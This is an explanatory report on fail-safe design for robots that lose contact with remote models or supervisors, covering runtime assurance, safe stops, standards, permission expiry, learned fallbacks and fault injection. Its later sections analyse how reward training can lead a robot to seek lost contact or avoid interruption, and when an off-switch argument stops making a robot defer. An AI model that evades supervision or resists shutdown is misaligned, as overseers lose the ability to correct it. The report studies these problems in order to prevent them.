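The machine can preserve this property by testing each new instruction before accepting it. On-board software predicts what would happen if the machine followed the instruction for a while and then switched to a backup manoeuvre. If the whole path stays in C and ends in M, the machine stores that path as its new plan. If not, it keeps the old plan. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) describes one such method, called gatekeeper. A machine that starts with a valid plan always has one, because it only replaces that plan with another valid one. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

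When the link is lost, the period before the switch to the backup has to be at least as long as the machine might take to notice the failure. Otherwise the backup could start too late.

The method can also be too cautious. Kim and colleagues point out that such filters reject an action if the backup would fail, even when carrying on would have been safe. Suppose a robot has to pass through a fire door where it must never stop. A filter that tests only one short step before the backup will keep the robot out, because the backup would stop it just inside the doorway. Gatekeeper tries different times for switching to the backup, so it can find a plan that takes the robot through the door and stops it on the other side. This works without a link only if the robot already has everything it needs for the crossing on board.

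Several robots can keep compatible plans even if their coordinator stops responding. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), robots share one charging station. Each robot sends a proposed path to a base computer and waits for a reply until a set deadline. If none arrives, the robot continues on its last agreed path and returns to charge in the last agreed order, so two robots should not reach the charger at the same time.

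### When a drone can no longer fly home

Suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from home, uses 12 watt-hours (Wh) per kilometre and needs a reserve of 20 Wh to land. Flying home takes

12 × 5 + 20 = 80 Wh

Below 80 Wh, the drone can no longer return home, even if the link is working and nothing seems wrong. Reaching a landing site 2 kilometres away takes only 44 Wh, so the drone has to switch its stored plan to that site before its charge falls below 80 Wh. Below 44 Wh, it needs a nearer site. The specification should rule out any flight that would leave the drone below 44 Wh with no such site within reach.

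The margin shrinks faster than an operator might expect. Each kilometre outward reduces it by 24 Wh, because the drone uses 12 Wh to fly that kilometre and needs another 12 Wh to return. A drone 5 kilometres out with 104 Wh left has 24 Wh to spare, so it can fly only one kilometre further out.

Waiting also uses up the margin, as it did for the drone in a headwind. If this drone has 82 Wh left when the link fails and hovers at 200 watts, it can wait only 36 seconds.

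*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a version of gatekeeper for such missions, in which C contains every state with some charge left and M is the area around the charging station. The drone's software also has to allow for the time between checks. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, accounts for both the charge the drone needs to land and the most it could use before the safety controller can act. After a low-battery landing, the ordinary controller regains control only when the charge is above 85%, which keeps the drone from taking off again with barely enough charge to land.

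The distance in the calculation should be the length of the route the drone will fly. EARS-Info estimates the way back by counting grid squares and ignoring obstacles, and warns that this estimate can be too short. If the drone above had to fly 6 kilometres around a restricted area, it would need 92 Wh instead of 80. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly accounts for the rest of the trip when checking each command for a car. A command must avoid an immediate collision and leave the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

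### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers enforce requirements like these with runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, verified controller monitors a complex one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Aerospace engineers have since applied runtime assurance to flight control and spacecraft.

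*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller performs the task but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller does something simple, such as stopping the machine. A monitor switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running.

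The design suits a robot with a remote model. The high-performance controller can run in a data centre, as long as the monitor and the safe controller are on board. If the link is lost, the robot switches to the same safe controller it would use if the remote model made a dangerous mistake.

The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the collision by braking. Counting the distance it covers during a timeout of τ seconds, the robot is in the safe set (the states from which it can always recover) only while

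v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where v is its speed, a its braking rate and d the distance to the wall. With a half-second timeout, the robot needs 3 metres. It can restore the margin by slowing down, which is often easier than getting a faster link.

A simple safe controller can make the robot less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the high-performance controller may operate only where engineers have shown that the safe controller can recover. If the engineers' analysis is very cautious, the robot will keep switching to its fallback unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues give a mobile robot several safe controllers and choose among them according to the situation, which enlarges the permitted region. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

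*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a neural network can share the same design faults, so a second copy of the main network may be a poor backup. If one copy mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, the other probably will too. Laser scanners also have trouble with glass, so a bumper switch may be the better backup in a building with glass doors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as an addition to testing and verification before deployment, because neither can guarantee that a machine will meet only situations its engineers foresaw. For example, engineers can test what happens when the link fails in a hundred places, but it will eventually fail somewhere they did not test.

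### A framework that splits the work between robot and server

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026) presents a detailed design for a robot that can use a server without relying on it for safety. Zhong, Liu and Wang work for a robotics company in Guangdong, China.

At each step, the robot goes through the following sequence:

1. A proposer suggests up to 16 short sequences of movements. Some come from a VLA model and others from a conventional planner or a library of skills.
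2. A world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions, estimates how each candidate would turn out over the next two seconds. It gives the chances of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing, along with the likely progress and its own uncertainty.
3. The system combines these estimates into a score and ranks the candidates.
4. A shield rejects every candidate that breaks a fixed rule.
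5. The robot carries out the first part of the best candidate that remains, then starts again.

The shield has no learned components. Its eight checks cover collisions with obstacles, collisions between parts of the robot, joint limits, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, forbidden areas, and stopping distance. The stopping-distance check applies the plan-in-hand requirement. After each part of a movement, the robot must still be able to perform a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for that type of robot.

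The proposer, the shield and the fallbacks run on board. The world model may run on a nearby server, and the robot never waits for it. If a ranking is more than 300 milliseconds old or the link fails, the robot ignores the ranking and chooses among the candidates that pass the shield.

If no candidate action passes the shield's check, the robot has four fallbacks, in order: stop safely, back up to the last state in which it had a permitted action, ask the proposer for more candidates, and request a human operator. Stopping should always be possible, so the later steps are presumably meant to get the robot moving again. A robot that has lost its link can't reach the operator, so it must be able to stay stopped indefinitely. The shield should also check that backing up is safe, because someone may have stepped behind the robot.

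Zhong and colleagues state as a proposition that every action the robot selects passes the shield, whatever the learned parts of the system do. This follows from the selection rule, since the score can only reorder candidates that the shield permits. A faulty, hacked or missing world model can therefore make the robot clumsy, but it cannot lead the robot to select an action that the shield forbids.

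The guarantee holds for the physical robot only if the shield's model of the robot is conservative and the sensor readings of free space are as reliable as specified. Zhong and colleagues list cases that violate these conditions, such as a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who walks into the robot's path after the check. For a delivery robot, the load matters most because it changes with every job.

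The team ran 600 simulated episodes of household-style tasks for each version of the system:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer only | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Proposer and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Proposer and ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Full system | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The second row approximates the system that remains when the link fails. The robot loses 7 percentage points of success and gets stuck almost twice as often, but collisions hardly rise, which is how a degraded mode should behave. Passing the shield still doesn't guarantee safety, since some collisions evidently got past its checks or occurred outside them. The full system succeeded more often than ranking alone, but not by a statistically significant margin, though the shield clearly reduced collisions.

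The shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot. A full decision typically takes 165 milliseconds with the server and 590 on the robot's own computer. The robot therefore cannot keep the same 300-millisecond limit if it runs the world model on board during an outage, because nearly every ranking would arrive too late. With the server, 0.4% of decisions reportedly exceeded 300 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took 310 milliseconds or more, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of decisions. Even at 0.4%, a robot that decided continuously would ignore a late ranking about every 40 seconds, so this fallback has to be part of normal operation.

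### The stable state depends on the body

The braking manoeuvre in that design differs between robots because a stop that is harmless with one type of body can cause injury with another.

| Machine | Effect of an instant power cut | Stable state to aim for | What has to work on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled delivery robot | Stops, if its brakes close without power | Parked clear of doors and beds | Brakes, and enough perception to reach the parking place |
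| Balancing humanoid | Falls | Standing on both feet, then sitting or kneeling | Balance control and battery |
| Arm holding a beaker of acid | May drop the beaker | Beaker on a flat surface, gripper empty | Gripper, and a check that the surface is free |
| Robot supporting a person | May drop the person | Person's weight on a bed or chair | Force control and enough energy to finish |

Most industrial machines are safe when the power is off, but a walking humanoid is safe only while its balance controller keeps working. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid told to freeze while one foot is in the air also has to put that foot down first.

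The Siemens team cut the wireless link to a Unitree G1 humanoid in four different ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced stop in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are not many. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve.

Whether a humanoid robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a given stopping routine succeeds with at least a chosen probability. A monitor triggers the routine before the robot leaves the envelope. The robot may therefore stop while its link is still working, because it would soon be unable to stop safely.

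*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step for a robot that is already outside the safe region. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if two estimates agree that it can. Otherwise, it lets its joints yield and falls with some damping. In simulation, the stopping routine worked from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, and most failures occurred above 2 to 3 metres per second. The check wrongly approved only 3.89% of the states in which stopping would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If these figures describe the same runs, the check must also have rejected roughly a third of the stops that would have worked, making the robot fall unnecessarily. That may be the right trade-off for a robot alone in a fenced area, but it seems a poor one beside a hospital bed.

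A humanoid can stand only as long as its battery lasts, so standing is not a final state. If the outage continues, the robot should sit or kneel while it still has enough power.

Freezing in place is a reasonable first step for the arm holding a beaker of acid, since it gives people time to move away. The arm should then put the beaker down in a spot it chose before picking the beaker up. If that spot is now occupied, the arm should keep holding the beaker. A gripper that stays closed without power makes holding it much safer.

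A robot that loses its link while helping a patient to sit down should usually finish lowering them slowly, and let go only when its force sensors show that the chair carries their weight. The robot must not take hold of the patient unless it can do all of this without the link.

### What robot safety standards require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its current edition (ISO, 2025) has separate sections on power loss, communications, restarting, and emergency, protective and normal stops. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares it with the 2011 edition and finds that it defines operating modes more clearly, adds a function for monitoring speed limits, and allows limits on movement to change with conditions. A designer could use these features for a degraded mode, for instance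 by lowering the speed limit when the link fails.

The standard does not cover most of the robots people will meet outside factories. It excludes medical, airborne, underwater and military robots, prosthetics, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. Another standard, ISO 13482, applies to some service robots.

Even in factories, the standards fit a balancing robot badly. The usual emergency stop, Stop Category 0, removes power immediately, as Ding and colleagues explain. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the whole emergency-stop chain has a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours. Nobody has such a figure for a humanoid's balance controller, so nobody can certify a stop chain that includes one. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to Category 1, but that category ends with the power off. A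 robot that keeps balancing seems closer to Category 2, which leaves the power on.

ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. The draft excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, so it would not settle what a humanoid should do with the beaker. ISO says a companion standard for industrial mobile robots that do not balance is also unfinished.

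Existing standards also affect how a robot resumes. The rules that Ding and colleagues follow forbid an automatic restart after an emergency stop, so in their test cell a person has to acknowledge every stop before the robot moves again. This rule works well when someone has walked into the robot's path, but if every slow network message triggered a safety stop, staff would have to reset the robot constantly and might start doing so without looking. A specification should therefore distinguish a brief pause for late data from a safety stop.

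The standards mostly deal with one machine at a time, so they are also little help in deciding whether it is acceptable for an entire fleet of robotaxis to stop at once.

### Which permissions survive silence?

The specification should also state how long each permission lasts when nobody can renew it. For the hospital robot, a reasonable list might be:

| Action | Permission during silence |
|---|---|
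| Braking, avoiding people, keeping balance | Never expires |
| Delivering bandages it already carries | Lasts 30 minutes |
| Delivering medicine it already carries | Lasts 6 minutes |
| Accepting a new job from a stranger | Ends at once |
| Destroying a blood sample | Needs live confirmation each time |

As with an armed drone's permission to attack, the times should depend on how quickly things the robot cannot observe may change, such as a patient's prescription. If such changes occur at random at an average rate λ, and the hospital accepts a probability p of acting on an outdated order, the permission can last for

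T = −ln(1 − p)/λ

If changes come once every ten hours on average and a 1% chance of missing one is acceptable, T is about 6 minutes. After that, the robot should keep the medicine locked inside and wait somewhere safe, or take it to a nurse who can check the order.

Irreversible acts need separate treatment because nobody can correct them when the link returns. Someone can retrieve bandages that the robot delivered to the wrong ward, but not restore a blood sample it destroyed. Permission for such an act should name the specific object, just as the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 limited a disconnected weapon to targets a person had already selected. "Destroy sample 4471" is much safer than "destroy expired samples", which leaves the robot to decide which samples have expired.

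Many irreversible acts also have a point after which stopping is worse than finishing. For example, a laboratory robot that stops after pouring half of a reagent may leave an unstable mixture. The designer should identify that point and have the robot check its link, permission and on-board resources just before the robot reaches it. The robot should cancel the act if the link fails before that point and finish it if the link fails afterwards.

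Doing nothing can also be irreversible. For example, a tissue sample may spoil if it doesn't reach a refrigerator within half an hour. A rule that only forbade irreversible acts while the robot is out of contact would allow it to ruin the sample by waiting. In this case, a person should authorise the trip to the refrigerator when the robot collects the sample.

### Telling people what has stopped working

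People near a degraded machine need to know what it can no longer do, especially if they depend on it physically. *Enabling Next-Generation Cloud-Connected Bionic Limbs Through 5G Connectivity* (Karaali, Farag and colleagues, 2025) describes a prosthetic hand that would use a nearby server to interpret muscle signals and camera images. With the server, the user could move individual fingers. If the connection failed, a controller in the hand would take over but recognise only a few basic grasps. The system might then alert the user through a channel that normally conveys touch, such as vibration.

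The handover has to be quick, because a prosthetic hand feels comfortable to control only if it responds within about 100 to 125 milliseconds. In the Aalborg University team's tests, sending a camera image and getting a reply took 172 milliseconds on the slowest 4G network and 41 on the fastest 5G network, excluding the server's computing time. So the hand could lose its advanced functions while still connected, because the user has walked into an area with slower coverage.

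The design is still a concept, and the team tested the network but not the handover. The related *5G-Enabled Smart Prosthetic Hand* (2025) also leaves a local failsafe for future work. But the example is useful for working out what a good warning needs.

The hand itself has to produce the alert. In the proposed design, the server computes much of the feedback to the user, so an alert that relied on the server would fail along with the functions whose loss it was meant to report. The alert should also feel different from ordinary touch feedback. If a stronger vibration normally means a firmer grip, a user who feels a strong vibration as an alert may think their grip is too tight, relax their muscles and drop a cup.

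The hand should keep its current grip during the switch, and return to full control only when the user is not holding anything. Otherwise a muscle signal that was interpreted as "hold" a moment ago could move one finger instead. The hand should also avoid switching back and forth between modes, because a user who gets an alert every few seconds will learn to ignore it.

A bystander needs different information from a user. Someone who finds a delivery robot parked in a corridor needs to know whether it is about to move and whether they may push it aside, but not that its remote model is unavailable. A light and a short printed instruction can convey this without a network, and the instruction will still be readable when the battery is flat.

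## Can safe fallback behaviour be trained?

Engineers can write rules for parking a delivery robot, but nobody has good rules for how a robot hand should finish tying a knot. Robots learn such skills from examples, so they may also have to learn how to continue or stop when the link fails.

A policy, the trained network that picks a robot's movements, learns only from situations in its training data. If the remote input always arrived on time during training, the training did not determine how the policy would act without it. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) warns that policies trained under ideal conditions often perform much worse when their information is out of date.

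### Blank and frozen inputs

The policy's behaviour also depends on what the software feeds it in place of missing input. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared replacing a camera image with a black picture and repeating the last picture in simulated tabletop tasks. They studied camera faults, but a robot that keeps reusing the last message from its server has much the same problem.

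A frozen picture was usually worse than a black one. When the π0.5 model lost its wrist camera at the start of a task, it succeeded in 21% of runs with a black picture and in none with a frozen one. It also knocked other objects out of place in 43% of runs with the frozen picture, compared with 5% with the black one, and pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for several steps in 36%, compared with none. The robot's movements were almost normal for the first 20 steps after a wrist camera froze, but by steps 50 to 79 they were almost unrelated to the correct ones, so a brief test could easily miss the problem.

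Training with black images raised the success rate in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others, so a designer who measured only success could make the robot more dangerous.

A safer approach is to mark the input as missing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies on examples in which some or all cameras were absent, either briefly or permanently. Their system can temporarily replace a lost view with a predicted one, which it keeps checking. If a check fails, the system stops predicting that view for the rest of the task, and the policy acts without it. With GR00T N1.5, this approach worked better than the same amount of extra training with every camera present, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

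### How CloudEdgeVLA tolerates delay

Peng and colleagues designed CloudEdgeVLA for a robot whose remote model responds late. The cloud part, a model with 7 billion parameters, uses a camera image and the instruction to compute an array of numbers called planning features, which it sends to the robot. The robot never waits for the cloud. Its own small vision network processes the current image, and an "action head" combines the result with the newest planning features to produce the next movements.

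The training uses pairs of images from the same demonstration:

1. The system takes the current image and another from 1 to 20 steps earlier.
2. The cloud model computes planning features from each.
3. The action head combines each set of features with the current image and predicts a movement.
4. The training pushes both predictions towards the movement in the demonstration at the current moment.

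The quantity that training reduces is

(1 − λ)·L_fresh + λ·L_stale

where L_fresh and L_stale are the errors of the predictions from the current and the older image. The weight λ starts at 0 and rises gradually, so the model learns the task before it has to cope with delay.

Suppose the older image shows the robot's hand 10 centimetres to the left of where it is now. That position doesn't help the robot choose its current movement, but the instruction to put the bowl on the plate still applies. The training therefore encourages the cloud model to send information that stays useful for longer, and the action head to take positions from the current image. Peng and colleagues point out that the training does not guarantee this result.

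They tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups of ten, with 50 trials per task. For each test they drew delays at random between 1 step and a maximum. Averaged over the four groups, the success rates were:

| Model | No delay | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | Up to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudEdgeVLA | 96% | 91% | 88% | 73% |
| VLASH, which allows for the robot's movement during the delay | 97% | 56% | 13% | 2% |
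| UniVLA | 95% | 36% | 7% | 1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, on which CloudEdgeVLA is based | 97% | 12% | 1% | 0% |

The last column is the most impressive, because the training never included delays of more than 20 steps.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because CloudEdgeVLA always has a current image, while the researchers gave UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT only delayed ones. A further test on one group of tasks, with delays of up to 10 steps, helps to separate the effect of the current image from that of practice on old images. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 3.6% of trials, and CloudEdgeVLA, with both advantages, in 94.2%. Either advantage alone would have prevented most of the collapse, since CloudEdgeVLA still succeeded in 80.6% of trials without the current image and 84.6% without the practice.

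In a small trial, a real robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. With an extra second of delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, and in 7 of 10 when someone moved the target during the task. VLASH failed every time. But the robot's side of the system ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, so the trial doesn't show that a mobile robot could run it fast enough.

All of this evidence concerns short delays. Suh and colleagues ran their tests at 20 steps a second, so 40 steps lasted 2 seconds. Peng and colleagues write that a long disconnection can make even the general information about the task wrong, and that a real robot still needs timestamps and a local fallback. It needs them all the more because the policy does not receive the age of the planning features. If the link failed for ten minutes, the action head would still be combining ten-minute-old features with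 new images and might reach for a bear that somebody had already put away, so a separate timer has to stop it.

### Teams that lose each other's messages

Robots that work in a team can depend on one another's messages in the same way. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes several earlier remedies. Message-Dropout randomly discards messages during training, and DACOM trains each agent to decide how long to wait for the others' messages.

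Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, trained a network to predict the messages that agents miss when communication fails. It learns most from moments when the team did better than expected, and less from random exploration. In one simulated task, one agent sees the target but not its own position, while its partner sees the positions but not the target. With full communication, the team scored about −24 (closer to zero is better). With no communication, it scored −103 using an ordinary predictor and −38 using the new one. In two of the five tasks, losing communication made hardly any difference with either predictor.

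The policy receives the predicted message as if it were real, with no sign that the link has failed. That is fine in a simulation with at most four agents. On a real robot, the software that controls the fallback would need information about which messages are predicted. Otherwise, the team might keep acting on predictions long after it should have stopped.

Much of this research also uses failures that are too brief. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), the test has a 10% chance of hiding all camera images from a two-armed robot each time the policy plans a new chunk of movements. Each chance is independent, so ten losses in a row would happen about once in ten billion tries. This resembles a flickering link, but a robot that enters a lift loses the link entirely for a minute, so training needs long gaps as well as short ones.

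A team can also be robust to lost messages without training for them. The robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) trained with every message present, yet their performance declined only gradually as messages disappeared, because they keep replanning over short distances using whatever information they have. When 95% of messages were missing, only one robot in the example shown finished its task.

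It may be better still to avoid depending on remote input, so a designer should check whether a robot needs it before training the robot to cope without it. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two policies for small drones carrying a load together. When one drone failed in flight, the policy that used every drone's state began to oscillate, with an average position error of 1.5 metres. The policy that did not use the other drones' states kept the error to 0.67 metres.

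### Trained, hand-written or both?

In one direct comparison, a hand-written controller outperformed trained policies. Phillip Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, simulated 25 drones trying to reach a defended objective and cut more and more of the connections between them during training. The resulting policy succeeded in 35% of runs with all connections working and 62% with three-quarters of them cut. A policy trained without these cuts succeeded in 27% and 35%. The hand-written controller, which steers each drone towards the objective and away from threats and other drones, succeeded in every run.

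The trained drones did better with fewer connections, which is odd. Training ended at the highest rate of loss, so they may have had the most recent practice under those conditions. The improvement may also be partly luck, because there were only five training runs and their results varied by about 30 percentage points. The rule probably outperformed them because each drone already knew where the objective was and needed little from the others. It would be hard to write a rule like that for a task such as tying a knot.

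Trained behaviour can also go wrong in ways that a rule would not. In earlier versions, Jiang's drones learned to stay away from the objective indefinitely, because the reward penalised them for being near it. Training could similarly make a fallback so cautious that it leaves a robot standing on a level crossing.

Penalising danger during training does not reliably produce safe behaviour. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone practised with randomly varied command delays and lost points for getting too close to obstacles. With a standard training method, it still gave up safety for a higher score. With a method that treated safety as a limit, it scored about as well and had few violations.

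For most robots, combining learned and hand-designed behaviour is the better choice. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of runtime assurance in which a drone's learned policy proposes each action, but the drone performs a fixed manoeuvre, such as hovering, if a separate check predicts a violation. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes another form, in which a simulated drone flying through a canyon switches to a conventional controller when it judges a learned action unsafe.

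*VbotNav-0* (2026) proposes more options for a robot that navigates with one policy in the cloud and another on board. A separate supervisory layer decides whether the robot should wait, work out its position again, plan a new route or stop. The design still needs tests of how well the robot recovers.

A designer could also let a learned policy make that choice, as long as engineers have verified every option. A hospital robot might learn from experience which alcove is usually free, while fixed software handles the driving and braking. If the policy chooses badly, the robot parks somewhere inconvenient, but it does not attempt an unverified manoeuvre beside a patient. The fixed software still has to check that the chosen option is safe at that moment.

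### When losing contact pays

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each completed delivery, and its supervisor stops one delivery in five because something looks wrong. The robot averages 0.8 points per attempted delivery while it is in contact and 1 point while it is not. Training that counts only points will reinforce any behaviour that happened to come before a lost link. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of a supervisor and nobody intends it.

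If the incentive were reversed, so that the robot received no reward while out of contact, it might instead learn to refuse any trip through a basement. Ideally, training would give it no reason either to seek or to avoid supervision.

Two well-known papers from 2016 approach this mathematically. Neither tested a robot, so their results are not evidence about how deployed robots behave.

### Safely interruptible agents

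*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, starts with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it fetch boxes.

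"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the task. It calls a robot safely interruptible if the robot still learns to act as well as it would with no further interruptions.

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from the reward r and the value Q of what comes next:

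Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in that situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced that action.

This example uses γ = 0.9 and treats each trip as a single decision. Stepping outside earns nothing in itself, but Q-learning values it at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because carrying a box is the best next action, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns and values stepping outside at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

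The proof for these methods assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and unlimited practice in all of them. A robot that can fall down a staircase and break does not meet these conditions. Interruptions must also leave the robot some chance to carry on and explore, although this chance may shrink towards zero.

The result also does not hold for every training method. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Kafadar and colleagues and Phillip Jiang both used such methods to train their agents. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the exact training objective matters more than whether a method learns from the actions actually taken. They also pointed out that a robot that learns to ignore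 changes to its actions will ignore damage to itself too, so it might keep choosing a movement that its worn-out motor can no longer make.

The main lesson for a robot whose supervisor has gone silent is to record why it stopped. If training ignores the supervisor's stops, the delivery robot learns as if every delivery made in contact were worth 1 point, so it no longer gains by losing contact. But training should not ignore link failures. A robot that acted as if its link would never fail again would set off across a road without checking that it could finish crossing alone.

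Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar problem open. A robot that knows someone will switch it off at 2 am every night should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. A planned trip through a dead spot poses the same problem. Their framework also assumes that somebody or something triggers the interruption, so an on-board timer has to trigger it when the supervisor cannot.

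### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person knows U and allows the action only if U is positive.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 70% and −20 with a probability of 30%. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person blocks the bad cases. The advantage of waiting is

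Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. Here Δ is 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as its aim is to benefit the person.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The argument also weakens if the robot is too certain about U, and a robot that is completely certain will defer only to a perfectly rational person. However, making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless.

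Silence removes the reason for waiting altogether. The person's answer is valuable because it depends on U, whereas a broken link says nothing about whether the action is good. If the supervisor answers with probability q, and the robot otherwise follows its own estimate, waiting is worth

7q + 1·(1 − q) = 1 + 6q

The advantage of asking over acting at once is 6q, minus the loss from the delay. Before subtracting that loss, the advantage is 5.4 if the supervisor answers nine times in ten but only 0.3 if they answer once in twenty. A robot built purely on this model would ask less often as its link got worse. When nobody answered, it would go ahead because it estimates the value of acting at +1, despite a 30% chance of doing serious harm with nobody able to stop it.

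Whatever broke the link may also make the estimate wrong. For example, a fire that brings down the network can make an ordinary trip dangerous. Uncertainty about what people want is therefore not enough to make a robot cautious when it is cut off, and a designer has to add fixed limits on what it may do without an answer.

Later papers relax the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with the robot's uncertainty as part of the rules. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that the main results hold only if getting the person's answer has no drawbacks, which is not the case when a car is waiting in a traffic lane.

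Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows, and show that the best assistant can then sometimes act without permission, even when the user is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. Modern code crashes the old system, while old code on the new system merely fails. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average value is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The gain comes from running old code on the old system, which a user who was always asked would refuse because the code might be modern and crash it.

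They also prove that letting the assistant send more messages can make it defer less often, although an assistant that can pass on everything it knows can always defer without losing any value. In their model, a better link never makes the results worse, but a designer can't assume it will make the robot defer more often.

Obedience to an emergency stop probably should not depend on such calculations at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as a stop whose value does not depend on the robot's task. Likewise, when the timer that replaces a silent supervisor runs out, the robot should start its verified fallback, however valuable the unfinished delivery seems.

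## How can fallback behaviour be tested?

A robot with a good connection may go months without using its fallback, so faults in the fallback could stay hidden until a real outage. Engineers can find them earlier by breaking the link on purpose and watching what the robot does, which is a form of fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that fault injection is necessary because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for engineers to wait for them on a working system.

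### Ways to break a link

Unplugging the radio produces total silence, but other faults need software in the path of the messages. NetEm, a Linux tool, can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt real network traffic. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a program that intercepts camera images or laser scans inside a robot, then withholds, delays or alters them. A separate script kills whole programs, which imitates a crashed server well. *AVFI* (2019), a fault injector for simulated driverless cars, can also deliver data in the wrong order, which shows whether a car checks timestamps or just uses whatever arrived last.

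Driving over a live network is more realistic but gives the tester less control. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), researchers drove a one-tenth-scale car over 4G, with delays of about 100 milliseconds to the car and 300 milliseconds back. They could test the effect of delay, but note that isolating the effect of lost data would require injecting losses in a controlled way or measuring them precisely.

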